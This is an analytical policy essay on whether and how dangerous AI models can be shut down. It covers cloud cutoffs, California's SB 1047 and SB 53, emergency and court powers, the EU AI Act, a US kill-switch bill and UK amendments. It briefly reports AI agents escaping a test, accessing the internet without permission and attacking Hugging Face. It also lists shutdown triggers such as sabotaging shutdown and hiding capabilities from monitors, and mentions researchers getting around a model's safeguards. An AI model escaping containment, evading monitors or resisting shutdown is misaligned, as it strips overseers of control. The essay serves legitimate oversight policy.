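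The shutdown was fast and legally secure, but it didn't last. Amazon preserved Parler's data so that Parler could move it, and on February 15 the site was back online with another host. An AI company might find it harder to move, because a large model needs specialized chips that fewer providers rent out. A small model would be about as easy to move as a social network, or easier.

Microsoft's case was slower because the company first had to find out what its customer was doing. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.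 Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company ordered a second review, and on September 25 it announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

Microsoft said that it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, which showed, for instance, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article, before the cutoff. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, so the cutoff was narrow and caused little disruption, but it came too late to stop the unit from keeping the data. Journalists' questions are a poor way for a provider to learn of misuse, because a customer can copy its files within days.

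### Knowing who the customer is

Microsoft knew whom it was dealing with. A cloud provider that rents out bare machines can see the account, the payment method, the number of chips and the amount of traffic, but generally not which model is running. AWS promises not to access customers' content except as needed to provide the service or comply with the law, and most customers would be alarmed if it went further. On Bedrock, AWS knows which model it is serving but may not know what the customer's agent is doing with the answers.

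This leaves a gap in the second premise. The provider can stop the machines but may not know they are running anything dangerous, while the developer may recognize its model's behavior in news of an attack without knowing where that copy is running. They would have to share what they know, and neither contracts nor technology ensures that they do.

US officials have tried to make cloud companies check who their customers are, much as banks do. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such rules in January 2021, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The department's proposal, published three years later, would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who used their machines to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing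 the rules.

Such rules would have helped a provider decide whom to call and made it harder for a suspended customer to return under a false name. They would have done less to show which model a customer was running, because the AI reports concerned training, and an agent causes harm during inference. They would also have missed the American firm in the Brown University white paper's hypothetical case, which had a genuine account. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered large customers of any nationality and required companies renting out computers to be able to shut down those customers' models.

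## California's SB 1047 and the duty to be able to shut down

California's SB 1047 would have legally required those who run an AI system to be able to stop it, which is the second premise of the unplugging argument. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Benesch the following week, called the duty a kill switch. The bill's term was "full shutdown". Legislators changed its definition three times before they passed the bill that August, and the last version was much narrower than the first.

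### What developers would have had to do

The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train at a computing cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that June, the most advanced models of the time had taken roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations to train. The bill therefore targeted models that nobody had yet built, though leading developers have built them since.

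The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. It did not define "promptly" or prescribe a method. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide that defends the bill, confirms that developers could choose the method. A court might have had to decide whether 24 hours, the time OpenAI took to reverse a GPT-4o update that flattered users, was prompt.

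Starting the duty before training makes sense, because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Unlike the federal AI Kill Switch Act, SB 1047 had no exception for structured testing.

The bill would also have required each developer to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer would have had to follow the protocol as written, make senior staff responsible for it, publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the attorney general on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

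These written conditions might have done more good than the shutdown capability itself. If a protocol had listed forbidden internet access as a condition, the OpenAI team that noticed such access in May 2026 would have had a written basis for shutting the model down. However, the bill set no minimum conditions, so a developer could have promised to shut down only in extreme cases. The main check was that a court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of similar companies when assessing whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

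The final text also required a developer enacting a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The February and June versions lack this clause. The duty is weak because the developer only has to consider the risk. The clause mentions shutting down "particular" derivatives, so its drafters seem to have expected that a developer might stop some copies and leave others running.

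None of these duties applied where they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Pentagon, which wanted to be sure Anthropic had no kill switch, could presumably have written a ban on one into a contract.

SB 1047 did much less to establish who could order a shutdown. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, would have let a court order the full shutdown of a model and the deletion of its weights. It would also have required a new state office to advise on which AI events might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. The final text had neither provision. It would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which might have had the same effect, but no official could have ordered a shutdown under the bill alone,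 so the decision would have stayed with the developer unless a judge intervened.

The attorney general could also have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a newly trained covered model, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. But the fine would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that had no shutdown capability but had caused no such harm or threat would have faced at most a court order to build one.

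### Three changes to one definition

The definition of "full shutdown" determined which copies of a model a developer had to be able to stop, and most of the changes to that definition concerned whose copies it covered.

| Version in 2024 | What had to stop | Whose copies |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | A covered model, "including all copies and derivative models" | Those in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
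| June 5 | The same | Those held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, except under standard licenses |
| June 18 (committee redraft) | "Any of" these: training, a covered model, its derivatives | Derivatives "controlled by a developer"; no stated limit for the model itself |
| August 22 and final | "All of" these: training, a covered model, its derivatives | Models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

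The phrase "a person" caused a problem in the February version, because the bill elsewhere defined a person as any individual, company or nongovernmental group. Read literally, the bill therefore defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy in the world that a government didn't hold. Wiener probably meant the person carrying out the shutdown, but a company considering releasing its model's weights could not have relied on that.

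The California Legislature's June 5 text replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or a person operating a computing cluster. It also excluded models that someone had obtained under a license with no individually negotiated terms, if the licensor did not pick and choose who could have it. In effect, this described a standard open-source license, which offers everyone the same terms.

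Two weeks later, the Assembly's privacy committee replaced all this with a short list. Its analysis explained that developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself. The committee also added the words "controlled by a developer" to the definition, but they applied only to derivatives, which under the bill included even unmodified copies. The committee wanted to close a loophole in the previous text that would have let a developer move an exact copy of its model to other machines and claim that most of the bill no longer applied.

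The redraft still had two flaws. The second item on the list was "a covered model", regardless of who controlled it, although the committee had written in its analysis that developers would need to be able to stop only models they controlled. And because a full shutdown meant stopping "any of" the three items, a developer might have argued that being able to halt training was enough. The California Legislature's August 22 text fixed both flaws by extending "controlled by a developer" to the model itself and changing "any" to "all".

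Amendments narrowed the definition to the developer's own copies in stages. Until June 5 the definition covered copies no matter who held them. The committee's redraft then added the words "controlled by" for derivatives, and by August 22 they applied to the original model as well.

The final wording had its own problems. The bill never defined "controlled", and it counted fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That seems to leave out the cheap adjustments developers routinely make, though a court would probably have treated a cheaply adjusted copy as a covered model, since it had taken just as much computing power to train.

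### One model in three places

Suppose a developer trains a covered model and runs it for the public on rented machines. It also licenses the weights to a bank under negotiated terms, and the bank runs a copy on its own computers. Then a thief steals the weights and starts a third copy abroad. Someone discovers that the model is dangerous, and the developer carries out a full shutdown.

| Copy | February text, if "a person" means anyone | February text, if "a person" means the developer | Final text |
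|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's public service | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The bank's private copy | Stops | Keeps running | Probably keeps running |
| The thief's copy | Stops | Keeps running | Keeps running |

The February text, read broadly, required something impossible, because the developer cannot reach the thief's machines and may be unable to reach the bank's. A narrow reading gives much the same result as the final text. Under the June 5 version, the result would have depended on where the bank's and the thief's copies were running. The definition would apparently have included either copy if it ran on a large computing cluster. The license exclusion would not have applied, because the bank negotiated its license and the thief had none.

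The final text leaves some doubt about who controls the bank's copy of the model. If the license lets the developer demand that the bank stop using it, a lawyer could argue that the developer controls it. A more natural reading is that the bank does, because the bank decides whether the copy runs. The same doubt applies to a model that Amazon runs on Bedrock under a contract with the developer. If such a contract counted as control, SB 1047 would have pushed developers to agree on emergency procedures with their cloud providers, which would have been useful.

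The bank would have had its own shutdown duty only if it had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the model and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Below either threshold, it would not have been a developer and would have had no such duty. But far less training can change a model's behavior. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning begins to do so after 50 to 100 examples, or up to about 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is at most about one 65-millionth of the roughly 13 trillion tokens GPT-4 was trained on, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures that the Assembly committee cited.

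This gap affects the Brown University white paper's hypothetical case, in which a firm turns a licensed model into a hacking agent. The final bill probably would not have required the original developer to be able to stop that agent. It probably would have required this of the firm only if the firm had spent a great deal on training.

To address stolen copies of a model, SB 1047 relied on preventing theft. Before training began, developers would have had to put protections in place for the weights, including against sophisticated attackers. They would also have had to report a theft to the attorney general within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, but the report would not have stopped the stolen copy from running.

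Two days before the Assembly voted, Fortune (2024) described full shutdown as "a way to pull the plug" on a potentially unsafe model. That was a fair summary, but readers could have missed that a developer could complete a "full" shutdown while two of its model's three copies kept running beyond its reach. This narrower definition was still better, because a law that required developers to stop copies they cannot reach would have made some of them lawbreakers without stopping those copies.

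### The duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 placed a separate duty on companies that operate computing clusters. The bill defined a cluster as a large group of connected machines that could train AI and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with the minimum capacity, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10^26 operations of the smallest covered model.

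The duty applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. In a hearing transcript that CalMatters published, Wiener described such a customer as someone "buying up enough cloud space to develop these massive models". The operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it meant to train a covered model, and had to keep records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to "train or operate" models.

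The word "operate" extended the duty beyond training. Once a customer was large enough to qualify, the operator also had to be able to stop the customer's finished models, whether or not they were covered models. The February text had required only the capability for "a full shutdown in the event of an emergency", without specifying what the operator would shut down.

This was the only part of the bill that could apply to a copy outside the developer's control. If the thief had rented an enormous cluster from a company subject to California law, that company would have needed the means to cut off the thief's access. But running a model takes far fewer machines than training one, so the thief would probably have stayed below the limit, as would the firm in the Brown case.

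The duty would also have required little new from operators, since they can already cut customers off. Collecting customers' details was probably the more valuable part, since it would have given an official or a worried developer someone to call. The bill did not specify when operators should use their shutdown capability, or protect them from a customer's lawsuit if they used it by mistake. An operator that ignored its duties would have faced a maximum fine of $50,000 for a first violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a covered model.

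### Objections and amendments

Open-source developers objected most strongly to the shutdown duty. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports their worry that only companies that keep their model weights private could comply.

The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2024), made the same point in an April 2024 letter to legislators, writing that the bill would impede open source by requiring shutdown capabilities and holding developers responsible for later uses they do not control. Wiener responded in June with the exclusion for standard licenses. CalChamber found the new wording hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient", and the committee quoted this complaint in its analysis when it proposed the shorter definition. The committee wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy" because the models they download would not contain a permanent kill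 switch.

The amendments almost completely answered this objection by exempting copies of released weights in other people's hands. The section-by-section summary states that these copies are outside the developer's control, so the shutdown duty does not apply to them. But they are also the hardest copies to stop, and the bill's kill switch could not solve that problem.

Some academics kept raising the objection after the definition changed. In an opinion article in August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that a kill switch would devastate open-source work, because developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. She also warned that it would hurt university research, which depends on open models. Her argument fits the broad reading of the February text but fits the June redraft poorly, because a developer would have had no ability to delete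 a model from a university's computers and no duty to acquire that ability.

A stronger version of Li's worry was that a cautious company might have kept its weights private, so researchers would have lost access even if no one shut a model down. The final bill still prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required them to consider what others might turn the model into. The sponsors' side replied that ordinary negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care, and that the bill only made this duty clearer. That reply is reasonable as a point of law, but it doesn't settle how cautious the bill would have made companies' lawyers.

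CalChamber also argued that liability should fall on the user who intends harm, because a developer cannot foresee every misuse. The legislature partly addressed this objection by excluding from its final definition of critical harm any harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled, and any harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

CalChamber also objected to an exemption in the early versions of the bill, which let developers avoid the shutdown duty and most other duties by determining that their model would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber called this a catch-22, because developers were supposed to decide before training the model but could not test it until afterward. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, a result CalChamber may not have wanted. Every developer of a covered model would then have needed a shutdown capability,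 however harmless it expected the model to be.

Trade associations also said that some of the requirements were vague and technically infeasible, and could carry criminal penalties. The infeasibility objection to the shutdown requirement was fair in February but much less so by August, when the bill required a developer to stop only machines or accounts it already controlled. The bill remained vague about how quickly and by what method a developer had to do this. Amendments removed its only criminal penalty, which was for lying in a sworn statement to the state.

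It was harder to answer CalChamber's warning that the bill might hold back technologies that could protect Californians from dangerous models built beyond the state's control. The bill would not have let California stop such a model if its developer and computers were abroad. Most state laws have the same limit, and it is no reason for a company in San Francisco to be unable to stop its own model.

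### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that his concerns were about which models the bill covered.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

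Governor Newsom's veto message does not mention the shutdown duty. This is only weak evidence that he approved of it, since a governor rejecting a whole bill need not comment on each part. But it would be wrong to cite the veto as a judgment that a mandatory kill switch is unworkable.

Newsom's criticism of the size threshold applies to the shutdown requirement. A developer would have had to prepare to stop its largest model but not a small one that was better at breaking into computers. This might have made little difference for hosted models, because a company can use the same controls to stop both.

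### What remained in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener followed their advice in his next bill, SB 53, which relied mainly on transparency. It required large developers to publish their safety protocols and explain how they managed catastrophic risks, without prescribing what the protocols should contain.

The original version of SB 53 had no shutdown duty, but the Assembly's privacy committee tried to bring back a small part of the idea. Its analysis for a July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer could have complied by disclosing that it had no such ability.

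Even so, the disclosure could have been useful. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer a supplier that could shut down a malfunctioning one, and a developer might be embarrassed to admit publicly that it could not. But a developer that answered yes would have revealed little about how quickly it could act, who could give the instruction or whether anyone had tested the shutdown. Like SB 1047's final definition, the proposal covered only models the developer controlled.

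Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 omits both the duty to be able to shut a model down and the committee's disclosure requirement. It requires the largest developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. A developer may include its shutdown procedures in what it publishes, but the law does not require it to have any. In September 2026, Newsom ordered work on a verified kill switch.

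## Government power to order a shutdown

The third premise of the unplugging argument is that if an operator refuses to stop a system, someone has the legal power to force it to. Congress has never passed a law for that purpose. Roll Call notes that Congress has not agreed on any federal framework for AI, which leaves the technology subject to state laws and general statutes. An official who wanted to stop a model today would have to find an older legal power that applies.

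### Stretching American emergency law

A president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation, but the National Emergencies Act of 1976 grants no emergency powers itself. The president must name the other statutes he intends to use, and each has its own conditions.

The most flexible law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president respond to a threat by blocking or prohibiting dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, so the president could use the act far more easily against a dangerous model from a Chinese company than against one from a company in San Francisco. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used powers derived from the act to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from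 selling to Americans, and gave it about 100 days to stop updating existing customers' software. Congress exempted "informational materials" from the act. Two federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok, and an AI company could argue that the exemption also covers its model's answers.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close "any facility or station for wire communication" once he has proclaimed a war or a threat of war. This might cover the cables into a data center, but it is doubtful whether it covers the computers inside. A rogue agent is also not obviously a threat of war unless an enemy state is behind it. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, is even less suited to ordering a shutdown, because its purpose is to make companies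 supply things.

States also have emergency powers. In a declared emergency, California's governor may exercise the state's police power, its general authority to protect the public. The statute lists cyberterrorism as an example of a disaster, so a governor could try to use this power to order a shutdown. The state's advisers recommended an explicit power this November, presumably because they did not want to rely on the emergency statute.

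In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop two models. According to Roll Call, it acted after Amazon researchers got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, and the model helped to find security weaknesses and showed how to exploit them. The department lifted the controls later that month.

Export law worked as an off switch partly by accident, because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A company that checked its users' passports could have obeyed the same order and kept serving Americans. Export controls also do little about a model that is dangerous even when only its developer's American staff are running it. But a company has few ways to challenge an export control, because Congress exempted export decisions from most of the court review that applies to other agencies' decisions.

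### What a court can order

A judge can order a company to stop almost any harmful activity if someone with a legal claim asks. In federal court, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in urgent cases before the other side can respond. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. To get a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer, the applicant must show that it will probably win the case, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest favor the injunction.

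Courts have used this power against software on many people's machines. In April 2011 the US Justice Department obtained a restraining order against the unknown operators of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. The order let substitute servers command infected machines in the United States to stop running the program that had hijacked them. The government could ask for this because investigators already knew how the program received its instructions.

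An injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly acts with the defendant. An order against Anthropic might therefore not bind Amazon, which serves Claude from its own accounts, unless the applicant had also sued Amazon. Applicants, like officials seeking a shutdown, need to know which companies run the model.

California has used the courts more slowly. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI 128 days after the agents broke into Hugging Face, accusing the company of endangering the public and misleading people about safety. He invokes public nuisance law, which is better suited to a continuing hazard than to stopping an agent's attack in progress. According to Boone, OpenAI responded that it had already strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. It is harder to persuade a judge that an urgent order is necessary when the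 defendant has already fixed some of the problems.

### The European power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Withdrawing a model keeps it from reaching new customers, while recalling it means getting it back from the organizations using it or disabling it there.

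A provider that ignores a request from the Commission under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. A company may challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but under the EU treaties the decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

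The procedure is designed for products that turn out to be unsafe, and it isn't quick. The Commission may evaluate the model, open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding promises in place of a withdrawal. National authorities have a similar power over AI systems, the products built on models. They can give an operator up to 15 working days (three weeks) to fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, which is far too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If the operator does too little, they can restrict the system themselves.

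The AI Act is also limited in scope. A provider could satisfy the Commission by blocking European customers while the model kept running for everyone else. The Act also exempts military and national-security uses, and most research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The research and testing exemption would probably have covered the unreleased model that did most of the damage in July.

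Another article requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", which is close to the plug in the films. The article does not give any official the right to press the button. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this requirement along with the other rules for high-risk systems.

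### Who must obey the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 House bill, would write an explicit shutdown power into American law. The secretary of homeland security would exercise it through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's computer networks.

The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill only if it runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or a similar mechanism. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

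| Who has the model | Would the bill apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with a large, established chatbot | Yes | It runs the model, sells access and has the revenue |
| A cloud provider selling the same model through its own service | Yes, if it earned $500 million from it | The bill covers whoever runs and sells the system, not only its developer |
| A bank with a private copy | No | It does not offer the model to others |
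| A developer with an unreleased research model | Probably not | Nobody outside has access, and there is no revenue |
| A developer that publishes weights and hosts nothing | Almost certainly not | It runs nothing, and a download is hardly a hosted service |

The second row improves on SB 1047 because the cloud provider would have its own duty to be able to stop the copies it runs for a developer. SB 1047 left it unclear whether the developer "controlled" those copies.

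The revenue test may exempt new models, the ones whose behavior people know least about. A model released in 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so if "such technology" means a particular model, the bill would not cover any new model until the January after its release at the earliest. If it means a product line such as ChatGPT, the problem largely disappears. The bill does not make clear which reading is right.

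A developer that only publishes weights would also find it hard to meet the revenue test, since it gives them away. Another company that hosted the model for paying customers could still have duties under the bill. CISA would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year and consider how developers make their weights available, so it could try to include publishers. Even if it did, a publisher still couldn't stop a copy on somebody else's computer.

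### What the secretary could order, and when

A covered company would need the technical capability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not explain how shutting down differs from stopping inference. It also doesn't mention stopping training, which was part of a full shutdown under SB 1047. The secretary might argue that the power to order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident extends to a training run, but a company would have good grounds to disagree.

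CISA would have to write the rules for this within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would have to consider, but not necessarily adopt, a graduated scheme in which a company first slows the model or removes a capability, then suspends it, and shuts it down only if necessary. The scheme could include moving hospitals and other dependent users to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down within 180 days, so companies might have to build the ability to shut systems down three months before those standards were available.

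The secretary could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of four events would count:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
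- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second event requires a minimum amount of harm. The fourth is very broad. One of its examples is a system that changes its operating rules without permission, which might include a coding agent that edits a settings file it was told to leave alone. The secretary could still step in, but the response would have to be proportionate.

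The words "has occurred" also narrow the power, because they would prevent the secretary from acting against a model that looks dangerous but has done nothing. This might matter little in practice, since concealment itself counts as an incident and the secretary could still issue an order before anyone got hurt.

Before giving an order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. After receiving an order, the company would have to notify affected users as far as practicable, confirm that it had complied, and preserve the model's weights and operating records. Preserving the weights makes sense for an investigation, but it also means that an order under the bill could never shut a model down permanently by deleting it.

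A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that petitioned at the last moment could therefore have its model switched off for a week before the review ended. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't suspend the order during the case, though it doesn't forbid the court to do so, and it gives the court no deadline.

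The secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 came to about $49 million a day, so a company of that size could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, which is a stronger threat because a company that defied a judge would be in contempt of court.

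### The exclusion for structured testing

None of the four events would count if it happened during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, and they would do so less if it could lead to a federal order.

But the attack that prompted the bill began in a test, so on the simplest reading, the exclusion would have kept the secretary from acting.

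A government lawyer could reasonably dispute that reading. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of any environment that OpenAI controlled. The lawyer could therefore argue that the test legally ended when the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were still trying to complete their test, and that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not limit to controlled environments. A court would probably not settle the dispute before the agents had done their damage.

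Even if the government won, it would still have to show that OpenAI was covered. OpenAI had not released the main model, so it had earned nothing from it. Agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part. Their involvement might mean the company was covered, but the problem with the revenue test would remain.

The reporting deadline could have mattered more than the order. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. One OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. If that counted as the company becoming aware, and the exclusion did not apply, a report would have been due by about mid-June, roughly a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If the 15 days were counted from July 19, when the decisive alert went off, the deadline would have been far too long.

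Congress could fix most of this by making the exclusion end when a system reaches any machine or network outside the test. Developers could still provoke their models in private, but an escape would count as an incident whatever the purpose of the test.

H.R. 9917 is unlikely to get that far soon. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants the bill passed before this Congress ends in early January. After that, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills, which were further along than Lieu's, had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation, although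 he had said in April that there should be a kill switch.

### Other plans in Congress

Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on November 19. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes it as combining safety frameworks and incident reporting with a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Because that phrase covers future harm, it might permit an order before any incident had happened, but it gives a company little idea of what would lead to an order.

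Senate negotiators have considered intervening before a model is released. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Blocking a release doesn't disrupt hospitals or payrolls, because no one depends on the model yet. But it would not necessarily stop a developer from running the model internally, as OpenAI was doing with its research model in July.

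The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, which could end California's efforts. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the oversight of advanced AI, has moved toward preserving state laws. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to a summary that one of its sponsors published on November 19, the bill would now let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, but the sponsors have not yet published matching bill text, Broadband Breakfast reported. A state power to order shutdowns does not clearly fall into any of the three barred categories, so it might have survived even under the original version.

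### Britain's last-resort powers

The British proposals are amendments to a cybersecurity bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) would let the government make regulations allowing a minister, the secretary of state, to order the shutdown of a data center or of AI systems running in one. Eleven other members, from both main parties and outside them, supported it.

Sobel's trigger is much narrower than Lieu's. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things: that important networks or computer systems had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or large-scale harm to human life. The minister could act before such harm occurred, whether the AI was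 acting autonomously or on a criminal's instructions.

The clause also has more practical rules for what happens before and after an order. Data-center operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, set up a secure channel for receiving orders and hold regular emergency exercises. Before resuming after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat, whereas H.R. 9917 sets no such conditions for restarting.

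Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to explain it to Parliament and try to arrange a debate. The clause would let an operator ask the High Court for relief, including compensation, but only in relation to separate enforcement powers. Those powers would let officials close premises or turn systems off themselves if they believed an operator was breaking the rules. An operator that objected only to the original order would have to use ordinary judicial review, which does not automatically suspend a government decision.

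One definition in Sobel's clause covers AI systems that a data center makes available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so the clause would probably miss a model that a company was still testing. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised clause in the House of Lords that partly fixes this. Under its text, in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), an emergency can arise from any AI system "operating from data centres", so the minister could close the data center whether or not the public had access to the model. The revised clause also extends the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and adds prison terms of up to two years for failing to meet them.

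Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Sobel's clause was before the House of Commons on June 16. The Commons did not add it to the bill, and the Lords version was on the list of amendments by August 21. The government rejected the kill-switch proposals in September, so neither clause is likely to become law unless ministers change their minds.

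### California's plan for a power of last resort

Newsom's order of September 2026 asked four experts to work out how companies and the state could ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous model, but it did not create a kill switch. The experts included Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies how law can govern AI. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting them and the state's emergency-services office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the report on November 18.

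The recommendations would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down if necessary, and would give the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

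That condition fits the third premise better than anything in H.R. 9917, which would let the secretary give an order even to a company that was already doing its best. It also means the power would not have helped with the July attack, because OpenAI never refused to stop its agents. For a long time, it didn't know what they were doing. In such a case, a state could help more by shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from the current 15 days to the report's 48 hours.

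An order would bind the company immediately, during court review. The report also recommends several levels of intervention instead of a single switch, so that officials could take a smaller step, such as restricting a model's access, where that would be enough. Its proposals would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

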